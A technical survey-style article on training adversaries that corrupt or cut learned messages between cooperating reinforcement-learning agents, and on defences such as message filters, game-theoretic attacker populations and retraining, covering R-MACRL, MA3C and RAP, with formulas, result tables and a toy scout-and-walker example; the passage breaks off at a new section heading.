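# Training adversaries to harden communication between cooperating AI agents

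## Cooperating agents, learned messages and trained attackers

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The agents may control cars at a crossing, units in a strategy game or robots in a warehouse. Each agent usually sees only part of the scene, so designers let the agents send each other messages. In many systems, the agents learn what to put in these messages. A team trained this way comes to depend on its messages, so it may fail if someone alters, forges or blocks them, even though every agent still works as designed.

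One remedy is for developers to train their own attacker, a second set of policies rewarded when the team fails. The attacker learns which messages do the most harm when corrupted, and the developers then retrain the team under that attack. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, call the protected team the ego system to distinguish it from its attackers. An attacker that exists only for training or testing is an auxiliary adversary. R-MACRL, the earliest of the main systems, sets one compromised sender against a filter that repairs suspect messages. MA3C, the method of Yuan and colleagues, evolves a varied population of attackers, and DMAC trains an adversary to cut the most important links. Later work applies the approach to teams of language-model agents.

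### Why agents with partial views send messages

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gave an early measurement of how much messages help cooperating agents. It simulated cars on a grid with one crossing. Each car saw only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and chose at each step whether to drive on or brake. An episode of 40 steps counted as a failure if any cars collided. With a simple feed-forward network in control, 20.6% of episodes failed without communication and 2.2% with it. With a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, the figures were 9.4% and 1.6%. Communication helped more as the field of view shrank, and cars that saw nothing still succeeded 90% of the time using messages alone.

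The benefit of communication varies widely with the version of the task. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the same communication method reduced the failure rate only from 26.9% to 22.5%. *TarMAC* (2018) reports a success rate of 74.1% without messages on its own hard map and 97.1% with the best method it tested. In the version that *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses, cars without messages succeed only about 30% of the time, compared with 93% in earlier work that let them share their full internal state.

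These gaps are differences between a team trained with messages and a team trained without them. A hostile message could do more harm than the gaps indicate. For example, a car that has learned to keep driving when a nearby car reports a clear road may enter a crossing where a car without a radio would have braked.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard definition: a set of agents, a set of states of the world, sets of actions and observations for each agent, rules for how states change and what each agent observes, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Every agent receives the same reward whatever it contributed, which makes the problem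 cooperative.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced R-MACRL, adds communication to this definition. Its version has a space of possible messages, a protocol that delivers them, and separate message and action policies for each agent. A time step then runs roughly as follows.

1. The world is in state s. Agent i receives a partial observation oᵢ and adds it to τᵢ, the history of what it has observed and done so far.
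2. Its message policy chooses an outgoing message mᵢ, given τᵢ and whatever it last received.
3. The protocol combines the outgoing messages into one incoming message cⱼ for each receiver j.
4. The action policy of agent j chooses an action aⱼ, given τⱼ and cⱼ.
5. The joint action moves the world to a new state, and the team earns the reward r = R(s, a).

A message channel is a one-way link from one agent to another, so N fully connected agents have N(N−1) channels. For example, ten fully connected cars have 90 channels.

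Partial views make the problem very hard in the formal sense. Finding the best plan for a single controller that sees the full state takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. The Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which Amato glosses as essentially doubly exponential. Practical methods therefore learn approximate solutions, many of them by way of Q-values. The Q-value of a joint action a is the return that the team can expect if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

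Q(τ, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | τ, a ]

A joint Q-value, which depends on every agent's actions, is hard to learn for a large team, and an agent that knows only its own history can't compute it. A common solution is to learn a local value function for each agent and a mixing network that combines the local values into an estimate of the joint Q-value. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target, which is the reward just earned plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

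In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), agent j scores each action with a local function, Qⱼ(τⱼ, aⱼ, cⱼ), which takes the incoming message cⱼ as an input alongside the agent's own history τⱼ. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. An attacker who controls part of cⱼ can shift all the scores, and the attack works once a bad action scores higher than the good one. Xue and colleagues recorded this in a StarCraft task, where a corrupted message from one agent changed the top-scoring action of a healthy teammate, and repairing the message changed it back.

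Most of these systems follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the policies of all the agents. Afterwards, each agent acts only on the information available to it. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes centralised training as typically taking place in a simulator and execution in the real environment. Basic versions of the scheme need no communication during execution, but the teams discussed here still exchange messages at that stage, and those messages are the part of each agent's input that an outsider might reach. Developers can also use the simulator to train attackers without endangering anything.

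### Hardening as a max-min problem

Adversarial training began with classifiers. Researchers found that a small, well-chosen change to the input of a neural network could produce a wrong output, and they responded by generating such changes on purpose and training on them. Applied to messages, the idea becomes a contest over the team's return:

max over π, min over ξ, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where m̂ᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ + ξᵢⱼ and ‖ξᵢⱼ‖ ≤ ε

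Here π is the team's policy, mᵢⱼ is the message from agent i to agent j, ξᵢⱼ is what the attacker adds to it, and m̂ᵢⱼ is the corrupted message that agent j acts on. The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker may change a message. The attacker's reward is −R, so the attacker gains what the team loses. The component trained as π differs between systems. R-MACRL trains only the filter, MA3C trains the team's policy, and DMAC trains the policy that decides which agents talk to each other.

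Nobody solves this problem exactly, because finding the worst ξ for a frozen team is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Instead, developers train an attacker against the current team, then train the team against that attacker, and repeat. The minimum in the formula is then taken only over the attackers that training happened to find, and the team may learn to beat only those. Yuan and colleagues describe such overfitting as a common criticism of training against a single attacker. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, one that learns against the defended team after the defence is in place. It also needs to measure clean performance, the team's score when no message is under attack, since a team that has learned to distrust its messages may use honest ones less well.

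Some attacks take less computation than training a policy. A white-box attacker, which has access to the system's internals, can use the network's gradients to find a change in the message that makes the receiver act differently. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) explains why this often achieves little. It separates an attack's success (the victim changes its action) from its impact (the team does worse). A well-trained agent often has several good actions to choose from, so the team may do just as well when the agent is pushed off its first choice. Reinforcement learning can train an attacker to maximize impact directly, but this takes much more computation, and the resulting attacker fits only one target system. Standen and colleagues therefore look for better gradient attacks. Xue and colleagues consider the white-box assumption too idealistic for many real cases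 and train a black-box attacker, which has no access to the system's internals.

### A scout and a walker

A small invented case makes the mechanism visible. Two agents share a corridor. The scout can see the target, which lies three cells to the left or three cells to the right of the walker with equal chance, but the scout cannot move. The walker can step left or right and sees nothing. The team earns 10 if the walker reaches the target within seven steps and 0 otherwise. At every step the scout sends one number m between −1 and 1. Suppose that training has settled on m = +0.2 for "right" and m = −0.2 for "left", and that the walker has learned these scores:

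Q(right) = 5 + 4m and Q(left) = 5 − 4m

If the target is on the right, the walker scores right at 5.8 and left at 4.2, steps right, and arrives after three steps. If an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.3 subtracts 0.3 from every message, the walker receives −0.1, and the scores become 4.6 for right and 5.4 for left. The walker then steps left on all seven steps. The success rate falls from 100% to zero, even though the scout reported correctly and the walker followed its learned rule.

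When the team retrains under this attack, an obvious solution is for the scout to send +1 and −1 instead. The attacker can then lower +1 only to 0.7, which the walker still reads as "go right", so the team loses nothing.

But with a budget of 1 or more, the attacker can move both +1 and −1 to 0, so the walker receives the same number wherever the target is. Better training cannot help, because the message no longer carries any information. The team can do no better than ignore the channel and guess, which succeeds half the time. In general, a team facing an attacker who can turn any message into any other can guarantee no more than it could achieve without messages. Yuan and colleagues call robustness without bounds "almost impossible", so they restrict their attackers. ε is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the messages. Yuan and colleagues use values from 1 to 25, depending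 on the task and the communication method.

Besides the size of the change, a budget can limit how many messages the attacker alters at each step and how many steps it attacks. In the model of Standen and colleagues, the attacker also has to keep both numbers low, because raising either makes it easier to detect.

### Noise, altered messages, compromised senders and cut channels

Random noise is the mildest threat. Suppose the scout and the walker, before any retraining, face noise drawn uniformly between −0.3 and +0.3 at each step. The noise reverses the walker's direction only when it falls below −0.2, which happens one time in six, and the walker still reaches the target in time in about 92% of episodes. The trained attacker, limited to the same range, reduces that figure to zero. A team's ability to withstand noise is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand a deliberate attack.

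An altered message is one that an attacker intercepts and changes in transit. The attacker may alter each channel differently, so that two receivers get different false information. Yuan and colleagues found an attacker of this type that sent a false enemy position to two units in a StarCraft battle, and both went to the wrong place. Standen and colleagues distinguish altered messages from injected ones, which are new messages that no teammate sent.

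In the setting of Xue and colleagues, the attacker takes over one of the cooperating agents. The attacker knows only what that agent knows and controls only the messages it sends, so the agent otherwise acts as before. The other agents cannot tell which teammate is compromised.

An adversary can also block messages entirely. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the DMAC paper, models this attack as a yes-or-no decision about whether to cut the channel between each pair of agents. The adversary's budget takes the form of a penalty for each cut, because without one it would have no reason to single out the links that matter. A missing message can do less harm than an altered one. If the walker hears nothing and always goes left, it finds the target in half of the episodes, whereas with the altered message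 it never found the target. In tasks where agents wait for a signal before they move, a missing message may be just as bad.

### The test tasks

Researchers test these systems on a handful of simulated tasks in which the agents have something to tell each other.

Hallway places agents at random positions in separate corridors and rewards them only if they all reach the goal at the same moment. In StarCraft micromanagement, a separate agent controls each unit in a small battle. On the map 1o_2r_vs_4r, a flying Overseer finds four enemy Reapers and has to guide two Roaches to them. This is the same task as the scout and the walker, with fighting added. On 3bane_vs_hM, three exploding Banelings must strike a Hydralisk together, before a Medivac can heal it.

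Traffic Junction is Sukhbaatar and colleagues' crossing, where agents receive a penalty of 10 for a collision and a small penalty for delay. In Predator Prey, several hunters chase moving prey. Xue and colleagues put three hunters and six prey on a 7 × 7 grid, where it takes two hunters at once to catch prey. Ma and colleagues use the same name for a different simulation with eight agents. They also use Cooperative Navigation, in which seven agents must spread out to landmarks without colliding. Yuan and colleagues designed Gold Panner, a grid world in which one of three agents starts within sight of the gold and all three must gather there to load it together.

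### The communication methods under attack

The attacks target existing communication methods, which differ in how they combine many messages into one input. CommNet, from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, gives each agent the average of the other agents' internal states. In a team of J agents, a change to one sender's message is therefore divided by J−1 before it reaches each receiver, so large teams dilute a single bad message. TarMAC uses attention instead of an average. Each message carries a signature, which the receiver compares with its own query, and the receiver gives more weight to messages that match well. A corrupted message with a well-matched signature might therefore avoid this dilution.

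NDQ, the method of Wang and colleagues, rewards messages that inform the receiver's choice of action and penalises all other content. In StarCraft, they could drop more than 80% of the communication without hurting performance, and sometimes one or two bits were enough. This saves bandwidth but plausibly makes each remaining bit more important. In Full-Comm, every agent broadcasts its own observation. The environment determines those observations, so the sender cannot move its messages further apart, as the scout did, and any robustness has to come from the receiver.

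T2MAC and I2C learn which agents should talk to each other. T2MAC evaluates each link by its strength and relevance, while an agent running I2C estimates how much another agent affects its own strategy before deciding whether to communicate. DMAC needs this type of policy because it hardens a team by changing who talks to whom.

| System | Communication methods attacked | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| R-MACRL | CommNet, TarMAC, NDQ | Predator Prey, Traffic Junction, StarCraft |
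| MA3C | Full-Comm, NDQ, TarMAC | Hallway, StarCraft, Gold Panner, Traffic Junction |
| DMAC | T2MAC, I2C | StarCraft, Cooperative Navigation, Traffic Junction, Predator Prey |

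## R-MACRL: one compromised sender against a message filter

Xue and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2021 and published it at the AAMAS conference in 2022. They start with a team that has already learned to communicate, and keep the agents' policies fixed while the attacker and the message filter learn. The filter detects suspect messages and reconstructs them before any teammate uses them. Developers could add this defence to an existing team without retraining it, but the team can't adapt its messages to the attack the way the scout did when it moved its two signals further apart.

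### The attacker's objective

Xue and colleagues pick one team member at random to be the compromised sender. This agent still computes the honest message m that it would have sent. A private policy ξ then takes in the agent's history, its incoming message and m, and outputs a change δ. The altered message is

m̂ = m + δ

or, in a variant, a weighted average of m and δ. The attacker draws δ from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, and a small neural network sets the mean.

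The attacker learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Apart from that limit, the attacker maximizes

J(ξ) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] − α E[ ‖m − m̂‖² ]

The first term is the negative of the team's return. The second penalizes the distance between the altered message and the honest one, instead of setting a hard limit on the perturbation. The attacker may therefore make a large change if the damage to the team's return outweighs the penalty.

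The penalty for perturbing messages seems to have been small. Xue and colleagues set α to 0.001, and the perturbations they report for Predator Prey are about 12. A perturbation of that size lowers the attacker's reward by roughly 0.14, whereas the team loses 10 for every catch the attack prevents. Xue and colleagues attribute the large perturbations to the scale of the messages. In NDQ, for example, the mean of an honest message can be anywhere from −21 to 21. For TarMAC, the perturbations were only 1.4 on the easy junction map and 1.8 on the hard one.

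The compromised agent otherwise behaves normally, because odd behaviour would make it easier to detect. The study leaves out implicit communication, in which agents inform each other through their visible actions, because an attacker would have to act strangely to mislead anyone that way.

### Detecting and rebuilding messages

The filter sits inside the communication protocol, between the senders and the step that combines their messages. It works in two stages.

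1. An anomaly detector takes each outgoing message and outputs a probability that the message needs repair. The filter flags messages at random according to these probabilities.
2. A reconstructor takes each flagged message and outputs a replacement.

The protocol then combines the replacements with the unflagged messages and delivers the result. With a method such as CommNet, which averages the messages, the filter must act before averaging, because afterward no separate bad message is left to repair. The filter cannot protect against an attacker who alters messages on their way from the filter to the receivers.

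The filter's main training signal is the team's return under attack. Xue and colleagues consider this signal insufficient on its own, because unguided exploration of a large message space can leave the filter stuck at a poor solution. They therefore add two terms that tell the filter the right answers:

J(filter) = (PPO term for the team's return) + β₁ E[ y · log h(m̂) ] − β₂ E[ ‖m − g(m̂)‖² ]

Here h is the detector, g is the reconstructor, and y is a label that marks which messages are malicious. The second term rewards the detector for matching the labels, and the third penalises the reconstructor for the distance between its output and the honest message.

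The labels and the honest originals are available because the developers generate the attack themselves, so the simulator has both m and m̂. Operators of a deployed team under a real attack would normally have neither the labels nor the originals. The filter therefore learns to recognise and undo the attacks its developers produced, and it may do much worse against an attack that looks different.

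The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, which it has to return unchanged. This should limit the harm when the detector flags an honest sender by mistake. But Xue and colleagues don't report how well a team with the filter performs when there is no attack, so it's unknown how much false alarms hurt the team. A later method, *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, has the agents give less weight to messages that look unreliable.

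A repair doesn't have to be exact for the receiver to choose the right action. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a receiver that scores three actions at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76. The attack raises the third score to 0.93, so the receiver picks the wrong action. The repair lowers that score to 0.85, which is still above the original 0.76, but the second action scores highest again.

Both stages of the filter were necessary. When Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, the agents recovered poorly. The agents also did poorly when the researchers kept the reconstructor but chose at random which agent's message to rebuild.

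### Results against a fixed attacker

At the start of training, the attacker's changes amounted to random noise, and CommNet's return in Predator Prey showed no obvious drop. The trained attacker cut the return by 40% when a failed catch carried no penalty and by 33% when the penalty was 0.5. These figures may understate the worst case, because Xue and colleagues froze the attacker once the return had fallen to preset thresholds of 23 and 20. They then trained the filter against the frozen attacker, and the return rose back towards its level without an attack.

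For TarMAC, they give success rates on the two junction maps:

| Map | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

The recovered share is the fraction of the lost performance that a defence restores. On the easy map, the attack lowered performance by 12.7 percentage points and the filter recovered 9.2 of them, a share of about 73%. The share on the hard map is almost the same, but the gain there, 4.5 points, is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The hard-map results are therefore weak evidence that the filter helps or that the attack does much harm. The attack may do less harm there because one compromised car has less influence among up to twenty cars than among up to five.

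In the StarCraft tasks, the attack sharply reduced NDQ's win rate. With the filter, the team won about 60% of its battles on 3bane_vs_hM and about 55% on 1o_2r_vs_4r.

The compromised agent is chosen at random, which is another reason to treat these attacks as a lower bound. Standen and colleagues tested ways of choosing which agents and messages to attack, as well as changes to the attack's timing and loss function. Their methods made attacks more effective in half of their thirty scenarios.

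### Retraining the attacker against the filter

In all of these results, the filter faced the same attacker it had trained against. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker learn again. CommNet's return fell by about 30% in the task without a penalty and by about 20% in the task with one. NDQ's win rate also dropped significantly. The fixed filter did not keep the team safe from an adaptive attacker, though the attacker needed more training samples than it had against an undefended team.

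The scout and the walker show how a filter can fail in this way. The scout's honest messages were +0.2 for "right" and −0.2 for "left". Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.3 has taken over the scout's messages and sends −0.1 in place of +0.2 and +0.1 in place of −0.2. The walker then always goes the wrong way. A filter can learn to undo this attack. Any message closer to zero than 0.2 must be corrupt, so the filter reverses its sign and restores its size to 0.2, which returns the success rate to 100%.

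The attacker then retrains against the frozen filter. When the target is on the right, it sends +0.1 instead of +0.2. Without a filter, the walker would still read +0.1 as "go right", but the filter changes it to −0.2, and the walker goes left. The same attack works when the target is on the left, so the success rate is zero again, and the attacker has used only a third of its budget.

Retraining the filter against the new attacker would not be enough, because a filter that left small messages alone would defeat the new attacker but lose to the old one. If the two sides simply take turns retraining, they may cycle through the same strategies, with each new policy no longer able to handle the opponent before last.

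### The response-oracle method

R-MACRL deals with this by keeping every attacker and every filter that training produces. An attacker population is a set of different attackers that developers keep together and use in turn during training. R-MACRL manages the two sets with policy-space response oracles, a framework from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The framework generalises the older Double Oracle algorithm, which solves a large game by starting with a few moves for each side and adding good replies as it finds them. In the newer framework, each "move" is a complete trained policy. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) describes the approach as widely used in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

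Xue and colleagues treat attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game over the team's expected return. Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Run every filter in the set against every attacker in the set, and record the team's average return for each pairing in a table.
2. Solve the game in the table. The solution is a Nash equilibrium: a probability for each filter and each attacker such that neither side can gain by changing its own probabilities.
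3. Train a new attacker against the filters, drawn with their equilibrium probabilities. Train a new filter against the attackers in the same way. Each new policy is an approximate best response to the other side.
4. Add both policies to the sets and run the missing pairings.
5. Repeat until the best responses are already in the sets, or until a maximum number of rounds.

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls the three recurring phases "complete", "solve" and "expand".

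The following table uses invented numbers. Each entry is the team's average return when one filter meets one attacker.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 18 | 8 |
| Filter B | 10 | 16 |

Filter A works well against attacker 1, but attacker 2 exploits it. The attacker can hold the return to 8 if the team always uses filter A and to 10 if it always uses filter B, so the best return a single filter can guarantee is 10.

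The team can do better by choosing its filter at random. If it uses filter A with probability p, its expected return is 18p + 10(1 − p) against attacker 1 and 8p + 16(1 − p) against attacker 2. Both equal 13 when p = 3/8. An attacker who knows these probabilities but not which filter was drawn can't push the expected return below 13 with either policy. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use each policy half the time, which keeps the team's expected return at 13 with either filter.

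This guarantee covers only the two attackers in the table, so the method trains new ones. Suppose a third attacker, trained against the 3/8 and 5/8 mixture of filters, reduces the return to 11, and a third filter, trained against the even mixture of attackers, earns 14.5. Adding both to the sets expands the table to nine entries, five of them new. If both were the best possible responses, the value of the full game would lie between 11 and 14.5. This gap narrows as the sets come to cover the strategies that matter.

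In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If it fails to find a stronger attacker, training may stop even though one exists. The table entries are also estimates from a limited number of simulated episodes.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* warns that the responses Double Oracle finds may not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. A filter trained this way could do badly against an unusual attack, even one that a sensible attacker would have no reason to prefer. MA3C later tried to improve coverage by selecting its attackers for diversity.

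### How much the game adds to a single filter

Xue and colleagues compared filters trained in the full game with filters trained once against one fixed attacker. They measured expected utility, which is the team's average return under attack, so higher is better. Traffic Junction returns are negative because the task only gives penalties.

| Method | Task | Trained in the game | Trained against one attacker | Difference |
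|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Predator Prey, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 | 1.01 |
| CommNet | Predator Prey, penalty 0.5 | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 | 3.47 |
| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, easy | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 | 0.16 |
| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, hard | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 | 0.47 |
| NDQ | 3bane_vs_hM | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 | 1.04 |
| NDQ | 1o_2r_vs_4r | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 | 1.37 |

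The game-trained filter scores higher in all six tasks, and the reported ranges do not overlap in any of them. The gain is about 11% in Predator Prey with the penalty, 8–9% in the two StarCraft tasks, about 4% and 5% on the easy and hard junctions, and 2.5% in Predator Prey without the penalty. These gains are modest for a procedure that has to train a new attacker and a new filter in every round.

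The comparison also has a flaw, because the two columns seem to measure the filters against different opponents. In an appendix, Xue and colleagues define the game-trained filter's score as its average return against the attackers in its own population, weighted by how often the equilibrium uses each one. The filter trained only once has a single attacker to test against, so some of the difference in scores could come from the opponents. A fairer test would train a new attacker from scratch against each finished defence and compare the damage. Xue and colleagues ran that kind of test on single frozen filters, where it exposed the weakness, but they give no such result for the finished mixture of filters.

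The utilities are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. If a 40% drop brought CommNet's return to 23, its return without an attack was about 38. Yet both filters in the table score above 40 on the same task while under attack. The two experiments probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain, so the utilities can't be used to calculate what share of the lost return each filter recovered.

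The experiments show that message attacks can be learned, that a filter can undo a known attack, and that a retrained attacker can get past a fixed filter. The evidence that the game solves this last problem is weaker. R-MACRL nevertheless became a reference point for later systems, and Ma and colleagues used it as a baseline for DMAC.

### Two compromised senders

Xue and colleagues also tested teams with two attackers. Most of their StarCraft tests used teams of three, where two attackers would outnumber the one honest agent, so they added a fourth unit to each map. They trained each attacker with the same method as before. The attackers learned effective policies in fewer steps than a single attacker had needed. The filter still restored the team's coordination but took much longer to train.

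On the map with four Banelings, the game-trained filter scored 15.86 ± 0.08, against 15.50 ± 0.29 for the filter trained once. That is a gain of about 2%, and the ranges barely overlap. On the map with one Overseer and three Roaches, the game-trained filter scored 18.39 ± 0.80, against 17.03 ± 0.53.

Xue and colleagues ran two attackers on the original tasks too:

| Method | Task | Trained in the game | Trained against fixed attackers |
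|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Predator Prey, no penalty | 41.64 ± 1.90 | 41.25 ± 1.21 |
| CommNet | Predator Prey, penalty 0.5 | 36.83 ± 1.71 | 35.27 ± 0.66 |
| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, easy | −0.70 ± 0.00 | −0.80 ± 0.00 |
| TarMAC | Traffic Junction, hard | −0.90 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 |
| NDQ | 3bane_vs_hM | 12.14 ± 0.35 | 11.46 ± 0.23 |
| NDQ | 1o_2r_vs_4r | 17.72 ± 0.84 | 16.77 ± 0.62 |

The game-trained filter again has the higher average in every task, but the ranges overlap in both Predator Prey tasks and on 1o_2r_vs_4r. The Traffic Junction figures appear to use a different scale from those in the tests with one attacker, where the same method scored around −4 and −9.

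In Predator Prey with the penalty, the filter trained once surprisingly scored higher against two attackers (35.27) than against one (31.91). Two compromised hunters out of three should do more damage than one, so the attackers in this test probably did much less damage than two compromised agents could.

In these tests, Xue and colleagues also assume that the attackers neither communicate nor cooperate, on the grounds that attackers need to stay covert. This lets the researchers reuse the single-attacker method unchanged, but it favours the defence. Because CommNet averages its messages, two attackers add to each other's effect when they push in the same direction, but without coordination they may push in opposite directions and cancel each other out. Someone who had taken over two agents could give them a shared plan beforehand, without sending any extra messages during the task.

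## MA3C: generating a varied population of message attackers

MA3C trains its attackers to cooperate, so together they can alter every message channel at once, each in a different way. Yuan and colleagues then retrain the team itself under these attacks, without adding a filter. They posted the first version of the paper in May 2023, and *Frontiers of Computer Science* published it in its 2024 volume.

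### One virtual attacker for each sender

Yuan and colleagues want the attack to cover all channels, because often only some of them matter, and an attacker limited to the others would teach the team little. They also want it to treat each receiver separately, because agents process their messages differently. A single policy that did both would have to output a number for every component of every message, which is N(N−1)d numbers at every step for N agents and d components per message.

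MA3C divides this job among N virtual attackers, one for each sender. Virtual attacker i alters only the N−1 messages that agent i sends, so it outputs (N−1)d numbers.

| Team | Channels | Outputs of a single attacker | Outputs of each virtual attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3, d = 8 | 6 | 48 | 16 |
| N = 10, d = 8 | 90 | 720 | 72 |

Going from three agents to ten multiplies the single attacker's output by 15, but each virtual attacker's output by only 4.5. Each policy therefore searches a much smaller space, although the ten virtual attackers still produce 720 numbers in total.

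A virtual attacker sees only what its sender observes, and it can't ask the other attackers what they are about to do. Any coordination has to come from training. All the virtual attackers receive the same reward, −R, and they learn with the help of a shared critic, a network that estimates how much reward the attackers will collect from a given state with a given set of changes to the messages. The algorithm is MATD3, a multi-agent version of a standard method for continuous actions called TD3. While the team's policy stays fixed, training repeats these steps:

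1. The virtual attackers alter messages, and the algorithm stores the states, the changes and the rewards.
2. Two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, learn to predict the attackers' future reward. Their common target is y = −R + γ · min(Q₁′, Q₂′), where Q₁′ and Q₂′ are slowly updated copies that score the next state and the changes the attackers would make there. Taking the smaller estimate keeps the critics from becoming too optimistic.
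3. After every five updates of the critics, each virtual attacker adjusts its policy so that its changes score higher with Q₁.

The adjustment in the last step follows the gradient

∇J = E[ ∇π̂ᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Q₁(s, ξ₁, …, ξ_N) ]

where π̂ᵢ is the policy of virtual attacker i, oᵢ is what its sender observes, and ξᵢ is the set of changes it makes. The first gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters and the second with respect to ξᵢ. Because Q₁ depends on the changes made by all the attackers, each one learns what works in combination with the rest. With CommNet, for example, they can learn to push the average message in the same direction. The critics still have to take in all 720 numbers in the larger team, so the split makes the attackers' task easier but not the critics'.

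In most tasks, Yuan and colleagues also require the absolute changes to add up to exactly ε, the attacker's full budget. In Hallway, an agent's observation is a single number, so this rule would leave an attacker only two options, +ε and −ε. They therefore allow any change up to ε in that task.

To test whether the split helps, Yuan and colleagues trained virtual attackers and a single TD3 attacker on the same number of samples. The virtual attackers did more damage in both tasks, 1o_2r_vs_4r and a version of Gold Panner. Both teams had only three agents, though, so the test provides little evidence about large teams, where the split should matter most. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (2022) found a similar advantage in a synthetic setting where senders transmit over two channels. A group of attackers there tended to reach higher rewards than a single attacker,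 which could settle on a poor solution.

### Why a team overfits to one attacker

The scout and walker example shows what can go wrong when a team trains against a single attacker, even a strong one. The scout sends +0.2 for "right" and −0.2 for "left". Suppose the attacker lowers every message by 0.3. The walker now receives −0.1 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". It can move its dividing line from 0 to −0.3, which returns the success rate to 100%.

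The new rule works only while the attack lasts. Without an attacker, both +0.2 and −0.2 lie above −0.3, so the walker always goes right and finds the target half the time. The same happens if an attacker raises every message by 0.3. The team has learned to cancel one particular change but no longer performs well without an attack.

Now suppose each training episode uses one of the two attackers at random. Moving the dividing line no longer works, because −0.1 has to mean "right" and +0.1 has to mean "left". If the scout sends +1 and −1 instead, the walker receives 0.7 or 1.3 for "right" and −0.7 or −1.3 for "left". A dividing line at 0 then works against both attackers and when there is no attack.

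*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind in each situation always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. Making the adversary random doesn't necessarily help. A standard adversary policy draws each action from a bell curve around a mean. The robot can learn to counteract the wind if the curve is narrow, and it learns that gusts cancel out on average if the curve is wide. Neither case prepares it for a strong wind that blows steadily from the north in one episode and from the south in another.

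Most earlier work looked for a single best policy on each side, but such a pair of policies may not exist. The general form of the max-min problem avoids this by letting each side choose a probability distribution over policies.

### RAP: several adversaries with random starting points

Vinitsky and colleagues call their remedy RAP (robustness via adversary populations). It trains a single agent, usually a simulated robot, while adversaries add small forces to its actions. Each adversary is a network that starts with different random weights. At the start of every episode, the algorithm picks one adversary at random, with equal probability for each. The agent learns from every episode, but each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in.

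RAP has no explicit rule to keep the adversaries different. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on the random weights and on randomness in training. They expect that if the agent learns to cancel one adversary too well, another will gain by pushing in a different direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries held up in both cases. This could mean that the three adversaries were weaker, so they also tested the agents on robots whose body parts had unusual combinations of friction, which the agents had not seen in training. The table gives the average reward in these tests.

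| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

Hopper gained a great deal from a population of adversaries. For Half-Cheetah, five adversaries gave about 13% more reward than one. Ant barely benefited, and did no better with five adversaries than with one. In a separate set of tests that varied mass and friction, Hopper's reward was slightly lower with a single adversary (1094) than with none (1182).

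Hopper's results improved with up to three adversaries and then generally declined. Vinitsky and colleagues kept total training fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less experience. They suspect that the agent then learned to exploit weak opponents. They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. A population might approximate the ideal mixture of attackers, or it might just raise the chance that at least one is strong.

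### ROMANCE: attackers that choose different victims

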